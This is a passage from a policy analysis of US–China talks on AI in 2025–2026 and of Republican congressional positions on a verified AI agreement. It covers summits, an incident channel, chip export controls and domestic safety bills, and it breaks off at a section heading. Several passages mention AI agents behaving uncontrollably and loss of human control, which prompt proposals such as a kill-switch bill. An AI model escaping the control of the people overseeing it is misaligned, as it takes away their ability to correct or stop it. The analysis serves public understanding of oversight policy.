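Vance sounded less certain three months later, when a New York Times interviewer asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A verified, reciprocal agreement is meant to address that worry. Vance is a possible Republican presidential candidate in 2028, so his opinion may matter after Trump leaves office.

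In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI. The two speeches are compatible, because Trump wanted to use AI to check compliance with a biological weapons treaty, while Kratsios was refusing international rules about AI itself.

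The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added visits to laboratories and factories, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would put American secrets at risk. Trump, by contrast, told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system. He did not explain what data the system would examine or who would run it, and there is no public sign that anyone has built it. The proposal suggests that he does not object to verification in principle, but it is weak evidence that he would accept inspectors in American data centers.

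### Beijing, May 2026

Trump met Xi in Beijing on May 14 and 15. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), they agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. They also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Around the time of the visit, Trump spoke of "guardrails" for AI, and Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups.

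The phrase about stability came from Xi, as The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) points out, and the two governments used it differently. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) argues that Washington promoted a set of deals, and Beijing a doctrine for the whole relationship. This kind of ambiguity helps two governments end a meeting on good terms, but in an agreement limiting AI it would leave them arguing over what counted as a violation.

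Formal talks on AI took another four months. Asia Times (2026) traced the first news of them to a Reuters report of July 21. Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear of falling behind, citing the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. Trump maintains that the United States is well ahead.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in the United States the weekend before Xi's state visit. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) reported that Bessent said the two sides had discussed the dangers of AI agents that behave uncontrollably and of cyberattacks by non-state actors.

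China's commerce ministry called this meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Biden's officials had already held AI talks with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Trade consultations are an unusual setting for a security matter, and Bessent's Treasury has led the AI talks rather than Marco Rubio's State Department, which normally handles treaties. This arrangement puts AI on the agenda whenever the two sides discuss tariffs, but a breakdown over trade could also disrupt the AI talks.

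On September 24, the day he met Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi did not seem to agree, since he used the meeting to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

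A day later the White House announced that the two governments had established a U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and had agreed to set up a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. The announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also did not name the agencies that would answer a call.

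The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement. It also reported a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese officials and state media still call it AI. The difference has had no practical effect so far, but a legal text would need a single defined term.

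Trump then told reporters on the South Lawn that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed the country was ahead by at least a year, perhaps two, and accused unnamed people of wanting to stop its progress. He also said he would rather not "integrate" with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Trump seemed to be talking about sharing technology, which neither an incident channel nor a pledge on military decisions would require. Verified limits on training would be harder to reconcile with his remark, because inspectors would need some access to data centers and records of how companies use their chips. Engineers might be able to limit what inspectors learned, but a senator who opposed the agreement could still quote the remark against it.

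Kratsios stated the administration's position more carefully. Stan reported that he wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue with China, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was objecting to an international authority, which leaves room for an agreement between the two governments that doesn't place them under one.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, four days after the summit announcement, Trump signed an accord with the heads of six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but Trump called it morally binding.

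The accord affects what Washington could offer Beijing, even though China is not a party to it. Outside auditors could supply some of the incident reports that the new channel would need. Beijing has also signaled that it wants proof that American rules bind American companies. A voluntary promise would not prove this, because any of the six companies could stop complying without penalty.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

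Nine days before the next summit, Bessent described a fairly ambitious agenda in a speech reported by The Straits Times. He said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected future AI work to show how two countries could compete responsibly. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always align.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In his speech to the summit that day, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said "it's got some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI and would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

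Trump's interviews from the same trip were milder. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He told NBC they agreed that some minimal safeguards would be good. When asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which cites Reuters.

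Bessent made the understanding on military force public the next day on CNBC. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", AsiaOne reported. The first wording would cover an AI system that chooses a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to begin a campaign.

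The Czech news site Centrum.cz asked in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. How much the understanding restrains either army depends on the answer, because if one approval is enough, software could select hundreds of targets after a general signs a single order. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI in order to make decisions faster than its enemies. A rule requiring a person at every step would slow those decisions, and would slow the American armed forces too.

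Beijing has not confirmed Bessent's version. In the Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz found no mention of limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's report. Xi's general principle is consistent with what Bessent described, but it doesn't commit China's army to anything specific.

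Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen covering strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations. But the military AI understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA.

### What each outcome commits the two governments to

President Joe Biden reached a similar understanding with Xi in Lima in November 2024, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions, because most military operations do not involve nuclear weapons. But both governments reported the 2024 statement, while the only source for the Shenzhen understanding is an American treasury secretary. Republicans can credit Trump with going further than Biden, though skeptics can reply that Xi has conceded less in public.

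| Outcome | Legally binding? | Verification | Do the American and Chinese accounts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (Biden and Xi, 2024) | No | None | Yes |
| "Strategic stability" (Beijing, May 2026) | No | None | They share the phrase but use it differently |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue (Washington, September 2026) | No | None needed for an exchange of views | Yes, except on the name |
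| Incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | No | None announced | Yes, on the plan to create it |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | No | Outside auditors chosen under a voluntary scheme | China is not a party |
| People involved in military decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | No | None announced | Only on human control in general |

None of these outcomes resembles the treaties that Republican senators approved in 1988 and the 1990s. Nobody could show that China had broken the Shenzhen understanding, because the governments have not defined what would violate it and neither can inspect the other's command systems.

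Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* for a "habit of talking" before an emergency. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the working-level and military contacts agreed in September could make stability less dependent on the two presidents. That will depend on whether officials actually meet.

### The November deadline and the G20 in Miami

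It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue met by November, as the White House had promised. Published accounts of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen describe their conversation about AI but do not mention a separate session of officials. The administration may count that conversation as the promised "exchange", since its September announcement did not specify who would take part.

The trade talks have left a clearer record. The Board of Trade met for the first time on November 13, by video, China's commerce ministry announced (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. He may be right, but that also means AI could keep being put off in favor of subjects on which both presidents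 can announce a sale.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his Miami golf resort. Their pending business is mostly trade, specifically cuts in import duties and a tariff truce that expires on January 10, 2027. The administration has not announced an AI agreement for the meeting.

A G20 declaration on AI rules is unlikely, because the United States has asked the group not to govern the technology. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports, citing sources, that Washington had also cut back the summit's agenda by July and regarded the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi. Any result on AI would therefore probably come from the two presidents' private meeting. Written terms for the incident channel would be a realistic result, since both governments have already accepted the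 idea.

### Chip sales and chip restrictions

While the administration talked to Beijing about AI safety, it changed its policy several times on which AI chips China could buy. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export controls, and in July it reversed that decision. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue.

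Few Chinese companies seem to have taken up the offer. In November, Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200. He attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips, which he estimated were probably many years behind. He also presented the H200 limit as Trump's "very firm line", since Nvidia's best chips remain off limits. Opponents of selling China any advanced AI chips would see the same policy as a concession.

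On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries. Companies that cannot import a chip because of export controls can get around them by renting time on one abroad and using it over the internet. The rule also puts chip exports to several countries under closer scrutiny. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the summit went ahead.

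The rule also exposed a dispute inside the cabinet. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, although it was formally a Commerce rule. The previous week, Bessent had faulted Commerce for leaving Megaspeed International off a trade blacklist. American officials were investigating whether a businesswoman connected to the company had smuggled chips. They also suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. When an interviewer asked about divisions over China, Bessent replied that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

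Bessent leads the AI talks with Beijing, but his department also wrote the tighter chip rule, so the dispute is not simply between supporters and opponents of a deal. He told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He apparently believes Washington can restrict China's computing power and still agree with it on shared dangers. Beijing may not accept this approach for long, particularly if Washington asks it to limit training while denying it chips.

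Chip controls could help an agreement win Republican votes. The treaties of the 1980s and 1990s did well when the United States bargained from strength, and advanced chips are one of the few things China cannot easily get elsewhere. Trump could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections. But each license he grants beforehand leaves him less to trade, and China's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that Beijing already values access to older chips less than it once did.

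### Three positions held at once

The administration's most consistent position has been its rejection of global rules. Examples are Vance's refusal in Paris, Kratsios's speech to the Security Council and Trump's attack on "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen. This position rules out an international agency that could order American companies to stop work, but it is compatible with an agreement that Washington and Beijing enforce themselves. Sponsors who wanted Trump's support would have good reason to leave an international agency out of the text.

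More recently, the administration has become willing to talk to Beijing about shared dangers, so far limited to accidents, non-state actors and military decisions. The United States can cooperate on all three without asking its companies to build less capable models. An agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists would fit this position well.

Trump's refusal to slow down AI development is the main obstacle to verified limits on training. He has repeated it before and after meetings with Xi, and he treats the American lead as a reason to accept no restraint. But his government has delayed or restricted some releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, and Trump said before the September summit that the authorities could step in when necessary, according to Arab48. He seems more willing to hold back a particular model that frightens his officials than to accept a general limit.

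Trump's statements are also a poor guide to what he will do next. On September 24 he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and the next day the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel. In Shenzhen he attacked attempts to control AI, but on the same trip he told an interviewer that minimal safeguards would be good. On chips, he went from blocking the H20 to permitting the H200 in eight months. He might therefore sign an agreement he has spent months ruling out, but Beijing would have to consider how long he would keep it.

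Trump has tied the US–China relationship to his and Xi's leadership. Ng reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..."

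## What Republicans in Congress have proposed, signed and refused

In September 2026 a Senate letter and a House bill gave members of Congress two opportunities to endorse a formal agreement with China on AI. No Republican senator signed the letter, and neither of the two House members who announced the bill was a Republican at the time. Republicans have done far more on rules for American AI companies and on restricting China's access to American technology. Work on either could supply parts of an agreement with Beijing, but Republicans could also treat it as a substitute for one.

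### The Senate letter and the House bill

On September 23, the day before Xi visited the White House, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using frontier models. All 17 were Democrats, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They wanted the two governments to discuss human control over autonomous systems and technical ways to verify compliance, and cited the verified nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a precedent. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in AI development.

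The letter is a poor test of Republican opinion because it called for a pause. Trump had repeatedly refused to slow American companies down, so a Republican who signed would have publicly contradicted him just before a summit. A letter that mentioned only verification and human control would have been a better test. It is also unclear whether Van Hollen sought Republican signatures.

Thirty of the 47 members of the Democratic caucus did not sign either, though they should not all be counted as opponents. The number of Republican votes needed falls to 11 only if Democrats unite behind a treaty, and the letter does not show that they would. IANS reported that their leader, Chuck Schumer, was pressing Trump at the time for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

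The House bill was a fairer test, because its sponsors wrote it with China hawks in mind. Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California announced it on September 22. According to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*, it would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding, verifiable safeguards with Beijing on model testing, independent audits, incident reporting and compliance checks. The talks would focus on loss of control, AI-enabled chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and major cyberattacks. The bill would also set up a government hotline and remove legal barriers that keep American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts.

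Several provisions address the objection that talks would help China catch up. American participants could not share trade secrets or sensitive security information. The Commerce Department would have to seek protection against distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce the abilities of a larger one. The State and Commerce departments would report to Congress every month. The bill would also authorize $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, to develop common standards for evaluation and verification.

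Arguing for the bill, Liccardo said, "We don't talk to the Chinese because we trust them," and compared talks with China to those with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. His argument is very close to the national security framing a Republican sponsor would need.

Liccardo's office called the bill bipartisan, but his partner, Kiley, was no longer a Republican. Kiley left the party in March 2026 after California redrew his district, but continued to caucus with Republicans to keep his committee assignments (Associated Press, *GOP lawmaker says he’s leaving the Republican Party*, 2026). Six days before announcing the bill, he said he would not caucus with them if re-elected (Morganbesser, *Kiley says he won’t caucus with Republicans if reelected*, 2026). Liccardo's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, lists Kiley as "I-CA", an independent.

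Kiley lost his seat in November, according to *Independent Rep. Kevin Kiley says voters want 'checks and balances' in government* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026). The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027, so Liccardo would have to reintroduce it with a new partner. A Republican partner would be better evidence of Republican support than anything the September bill produced. The new Democratic majority could pass the bill in the House without Republicans, but supporters would still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate to end a filibuster.

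Even if the bill became law, the president would decide how seriously to negotiate. Presidents of both parties have treated Congress's instructions about diplomacy as advice. The bill's funding for CAISI and permission for experts to talk would be more certain to take effect.

### Loss of control as a domestic problem

Republicans have been more willing to join Democrats on rules for American companies than on talks with China. In September, Representative Sara Jacobs of California joined other House Democrats in a letter urging the administration to hold sustained talks with China on AI safety. In November, she, Don Beyer of Virginia and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, released an outline of a law on frontier AI in the United States. Maloy said companies should be able to show that they had "done their homework" before their most powerful systems went into wide use, according to Office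 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The law would require safety plans and incident reports, set civil penalties for violations and create emergency powers to stop a dangerous model.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has backed stronger government powers over out-of-control models. In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face breach, he cosponsored Democrat Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to reduce a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down completely. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve evidence, including the model's weights, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's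 *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting a month earlier. He supports further progress in AI, and described the kill switch as "stewardship", meaning that people should keep the ability to control what they build (quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*).

Moran's two bills concern American law, but they would remove some obstacles to an agreement with China. Under both, Washington would receive incident reports that it could pass on through the new channel. The kill switch bill would also let the government keep a promise to Beijing to stop a dangerous model in an emergency. It probably would not let the government enforce a general cap on training compute.

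Representative Jay Obernolte of California has the most developed Republican proposal. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), his FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan, would require frontier AI developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. The bill came out of a larger package that would also put a three-year pause on state laws about how companies build AI models. Maloy and her partners instead want a federal minimum that states can exceed. This dispute may delay a law even though both sides want incident reports and outside checks.

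Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte voted against certifying the 2020 election results and that Trump has endorsed him several times. His proposal therefore shows that concern about frontier models is not confined to Republicans who have broken with the president. But when Obernolte described the package's progress in September, none of its bills had reached the House floor. He hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

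These bills would require incident reporting and outside review, which could also help meet Beijing's demand for proof that American rules bind American companies.

One Republican, Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, joined Democrat George Whitesides in introducing a bill in response to *Pacing the Frontier*. In that July statement, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Harrigan and Whitesides introduced the bill a month after the Hugging Face breach. It would have CAISI track how well AI systems conduct AI research by themselves and let it ask companies in its testing program for internal figures, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office.

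The bill covers the American part of what the employees wanted. Harrigan said it would give the government visibility into these capabilities, and his statement did not mention China or an agreement. Still, two governments could not agree to slow such research without some way to measure it, so his bill would be useful preparation even if he opposed a later agreement.

Four other prominent Republicans have spoken about AI risk or worked on AI rules, and some have committed to more than others. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session of Congress, which would make AI a higher priority but leaves open what Congress should enact.

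Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. A year earlier, he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to Energy Department testing before release. The tests would cover loss of control, and a company that deployed a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

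Hawley also shows that a senator can worry about AI without favoring talks with Beijing. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to stop AI trade with China and forbid American companies from doing AI research there or with Chinese partners. The bill would cut many existing ties between experts in the two countries, whereas Liccardo's would make it easier for them to meet. Hawley might still accept an agreement enforced by government inspectors that left the separation in place, as Reagan did with Moscow. But supporters would have to persuade him, because his record on AI safety alone does not imply that he would.

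John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate Republican leader, has worked on a federal framework for AI for several years. In 2023 he and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have had companies assess and certify their own highest-risk systems. Thune has thus accepted some federal rules, but they are lighter than Hawley's and would produce fewer of the independent checks that an agreement needs.

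Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, has said that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. He seems to assume that China will build them whatever the United States does. A verified agreement would be meant to change what China does, so his preference is not strictly an argument against one, but it does suggest he would want proof of Chinese compliance before accepting any limit on American weapons.

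Republican senators have voted almost unanimously on AI rules once, in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure from Trump's tax and spending bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Cruz had championed the measure but voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The vote showed that Republican senators would sometimes reject what large AI companies wanted. But many objected out of concern for their states or children's safety, so the vote is weak evidence of how they would treat an agreement with a foreign government.

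### Restrictions on China as leverage or as a substitute

House Republicans have a longer voting record on restricting China. On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the China AI Power Report Act 47–0, according to The Siasat Daily, an Indian newspaper. The bill would require the secretaries of commerce and state to report every year for three years on China's AI chips, factories, data centers, computing capacity and models, and its attempts to evade export controls. The reports would be unclassified but could include a classified annex.

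Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, included the act in a package of four bills. A second bill would extend the time limit for bringing export control cases from five years to ten, because smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover. A third would order a review of whether blacklisted Chinese companies were getting restricted products through affiliates in the United States. The fourth would let the Commerce Department's export control bureau hire up to 25 outside specialists.

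The 47 to 0 vote is weak evidence of Republican support for an agreement, because a reporting requirement costs American companies almost nothing and a member can support it whether he wants to negotiate with China or defeat it. Republicans also backed stricter measures. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to Chinese customers who rent restricted chips over the internet, a practice the Commerce Department moved against in November. The same month, the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, to let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had publicly opposed Mast's bill, so the Republicans who supported it were willing to go against the administration to be tougher on China.

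Such measures could help an agreement in two ways, first by providing information. In 1988 Helms could exploit uncertainty about the number of Soviet SS-20s. If China ever declared its data centers under an AI agreement, Washington could compare the declaration with annual estimates. Public estimates would also give senators a common starting point, though skeptics could use any large uncertainty in them to argue that verification was hopeless.

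Chips that report their location could also provide information. The Chip Security Act, whose lead Republican sponsors are Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the act, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted about 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. It says location checks would need neither new hardware nor a switch for disabling chips remotely.

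A location check designed to catch smugglers would give inspectors only part of what they would need to verify an agreement, because it would not show what a chip was computing or cover chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves. Beijing also distrusts the technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Joint verification would probably require a system that experts from both countries could examine.

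The second possible use of the controls is as leverage. Tarun Chhabra, then head of national security at Anthropic, told a subcommittee led by Republican Pete Ricketts of Nebraska that chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He called chipmaking equipment "a decisive point of strategic leverage". He wanted to keep America ahead rather than trade the controls for inspections. He also spoke for a company, so his testimony is not evidence of what Ricketts or any other Republican on the panel would accept.

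Ricketts and Democrat Chris Coons then introduced a bill that would block for 30 months the sale of chips more advanced than those already permitted. This would protect American leverage from a president who might give chips away for a trade deal, but it would also prevent him from offering them to Beijing in exchange for inspections unless Congress changed the law. Supporters of an agreement could address this with a congressional-executive agreement, in which one bill would approve the agreement's limits and relax the chip controls, but senators who had voted for the controls would then have to vote to loosen them.

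Some Republicans may see no need for a bargain. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Jim Banks of Indiana said that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI, and Tim Scott of South Carolina said the country could not let China gain an edge (Quaggin 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Cotton and Coons have introduced a resolution on preserving American dominance in AI, which applauds efforts to keep advanced chips from China, according to WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance*. A senator who expects those efforts to keep China permanently behind has little reason to accept limits on American companies.

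In June 2025, John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described AI as the center of a new Cold War. He was promoting a bill to keep Chinese AI out of American government agencies (The Washington Times, 2025). Liccardo and Van Hollen also invoke the Cold War, but they have arms control in mind, while Moolenaar was calling for an end to Chinese theft and subversion. The comparison alone will therefore not bring the two sides together.

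In 1979, NATO decided to deploy new missiles while offering to negotiate their removal. Congressional Republicans have applied similar pressure through bills to restrict chips, remote access and investment, but they have not yet paired it with an offer. For example, they could say which controls Congress would relax if China opened its data centers to inspection. Without such an offer, Beijing has reason to expect that the controls will stay whatever it agrees to.

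### The Republicans who leave and those who remain

Fifteen of the Republicans who served in the Senate before the midterms will no longer be there when the new Senate convenes on January 3. Democrats will hold nine of their seats and other Republicans will hold six.

| State | Departing Republican | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Dan Sullivan | Mary Peltola (D) |
| Iowa | Joni Ernst | Josh Turek (D) |
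| Kansas | Roger Marshall | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Maine | Susan Collins | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Mississippi | Cindy Hyde-Smith | Scott Colom (D) |
| North Carolina | Thom Tillis | Roy Cooper (D) |
| Ohio | Jon Husted | Sherrod Brown (D) |
| South Carolina | Darline Graham | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Texas | John Cornyn | James Talarico (D) |
| Alabama | Tommy Tuberville | Barry Moore (R) |
| Kentucky | Mitch McConnell | Andy Barr (R) |
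| Louisiana | Bill Cassidy | Julia Letlow (R) |
| Montana | Steve Daines | Kurt Alme (R) |
| Oklahoma | Alan Armstrong | Kevin Hern (R) |
| Wyoming | Cynthia Lummis | Harriet Hageman (R) |

Several of the departing Republicans are known for disagreeing with Trump. Grisales (2026), in *They're leaving Congress with nothing to lose, spelling potential trouble for Trump*, described Cassidy, Cornyn and Tillis as freer to complicate his agenda during their last months in office. But they leave in January, and the administration has no AI treaty for them to vote on before then.

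Independence from Trump is a poor guide to how a senator would vote on an AI agreement. In 2025, Tillis cast the only vote to keep the measure against state AI laws. Cornyn defended alliances and bipartisan compromise in his farewell speech on December 3, according to Texas Public Radio's *Sen. John Cornyn uses farewell speech to defend legacy, indirectly criticizing Trump* (2026). But he had also sponsored the FIGHT China Act, a bill to restrict American investment in Chinese technology. Barr, who sponsored the bill in the House according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, now takes McConnell's Senate seat.

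Past treaty votes are more informative, although few of the 44 remaining Republicans have cast them. Seven were in the Senate when it voted on New START in 2010, and of those only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska voted for the treaty. Thune, Charles Grassley of Iowa, Mike Crapo and Jim Risch of Idaho, John Barrasso of Wyoming and Roger Wicker of Mississippi voted against it. Among the Republicans who are leaving, McConnell and Cornyn voted against it and Collins voted for it, so judging by New START alone, supporters of arms control lost one proven Republican vote in the election.

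The older votes suggest that some of the six opponents could be persuaded. Grassley voted for the INF Treaty in 1988, and he will be the only Republican left in the Senate who did. He and Crapo were both senators in 2003, when every senator who voted supported the Moscow Treaty. Republican presidents signed both of those treaties, while Obama signed New START. If that pattern holds, these senators would be more likely to support a treaty signed by Trump than their 2010 record implies.

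In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve the Kigali Amendment, which commits its members to phase down a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Twenty-one Republicans voted for it under a Democratic president. American manufacturers wanted the agreement. Before the final vote, senators unanimously attached a declaration that China should not get the easier terms reserved for developing countries. Republican senators might want a similar condition on an AI treaty, such as the same inspection rights in both countries before any limit took effect.

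If Republicans supported an AI agreement at the rate they supported the Kigali Amendment, 18 of the 44 would vote yes, which would be enough even if five Democrats defected. But AI companies have more to lose from a cap on training than air conditioner makers had from Kigali, and a mistake about refrigerants would not put American security at risk.

The incoming Republicans have no record on treaties, because the House does not vote on them. Some have close ties to Trump. Moore, a member of the conservative House Freedom Caucus, has boasted that he was the first elected official to endorse Trump in 2015, according to CBS News' *Meet the 19 new senators set to be sworn in*. Such loyalty could help an agreement that Trump had signed and was promoting. That support could disappear quickly if he changed his mind, or if the vote came after he left office and the party's next leader opposed the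 deal.

Thune will lead Senate Republicans for another two years. They re-elected him without opposition in November, after Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and several other conservatives tried to delay the decision, according to CBS News' *Thune reelected as Senate GOP leader after brutal midterm losses*. Like Bob Dole in 1988, he will lead a Republican minority under a Republican president. Dole hesitated over the INF Treaty but then helped bring it to a vote. If Thune did the same for an AI agreement, he could negotiate the conditions other Republicans wanted and make it politically safer for them to support it, though some of the conservatives who tried to delay his re-election might accuse him of giving in to China.

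Democrats will run the Senate and its committees in 2027, so Thune will not control whether a treaty reaches the floor. Risch, who led much of the opposition to New START in committee, will lose the chairmanship of the Foreign Relations Committee. Helms used that post in 1997 to extract concessions before releasing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Republican opponents will have to rely on amendments, conditions and the two-thirds requirement.

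### How far these positions predict a vote

Interviews are the weakest evidence, because a senator who says that America must beat China has not said what he would do with a verified agreement. Letters and cosponsorships commit members more, because they put a member's name on a specific request or text. But most bills never reach a vote, so a member can sponsor one to show concern without having to decide whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

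Recorded votes are better predictors, but how much they predict depends on the subject of the vote. The January votes on chips suggest that many House Republicans would resist an agreement that gave China better hardware, but they don't show whether the same members would oppose inspections or an incident channel. No Republican has yet had to choose, in a recorded vote, between a verified limit on both countries and no limit on either.

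Republicans have also changed their positions once negotiators settled the terms, as Dole did on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Early opposition to an AI agreement could therefore be a way to bargain over its text.

Congress could also restrict contact with China through a spending bill, before any treaty reached the Senate. It did so in space policy in 2011, when Republican Representative Frank Wolf secured a provision barring NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without specific authorization. Congress has renewed versions of it ever since. A similar provision on AI could stop American officials from staffing an incident channel or exchanging testing methods. Democrats could probably keep it out of spending bills while they control both chambers, but a vote on it would show how many Republicans oppose any talks with Beijing.

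## The conservative arguments for and against an agreement

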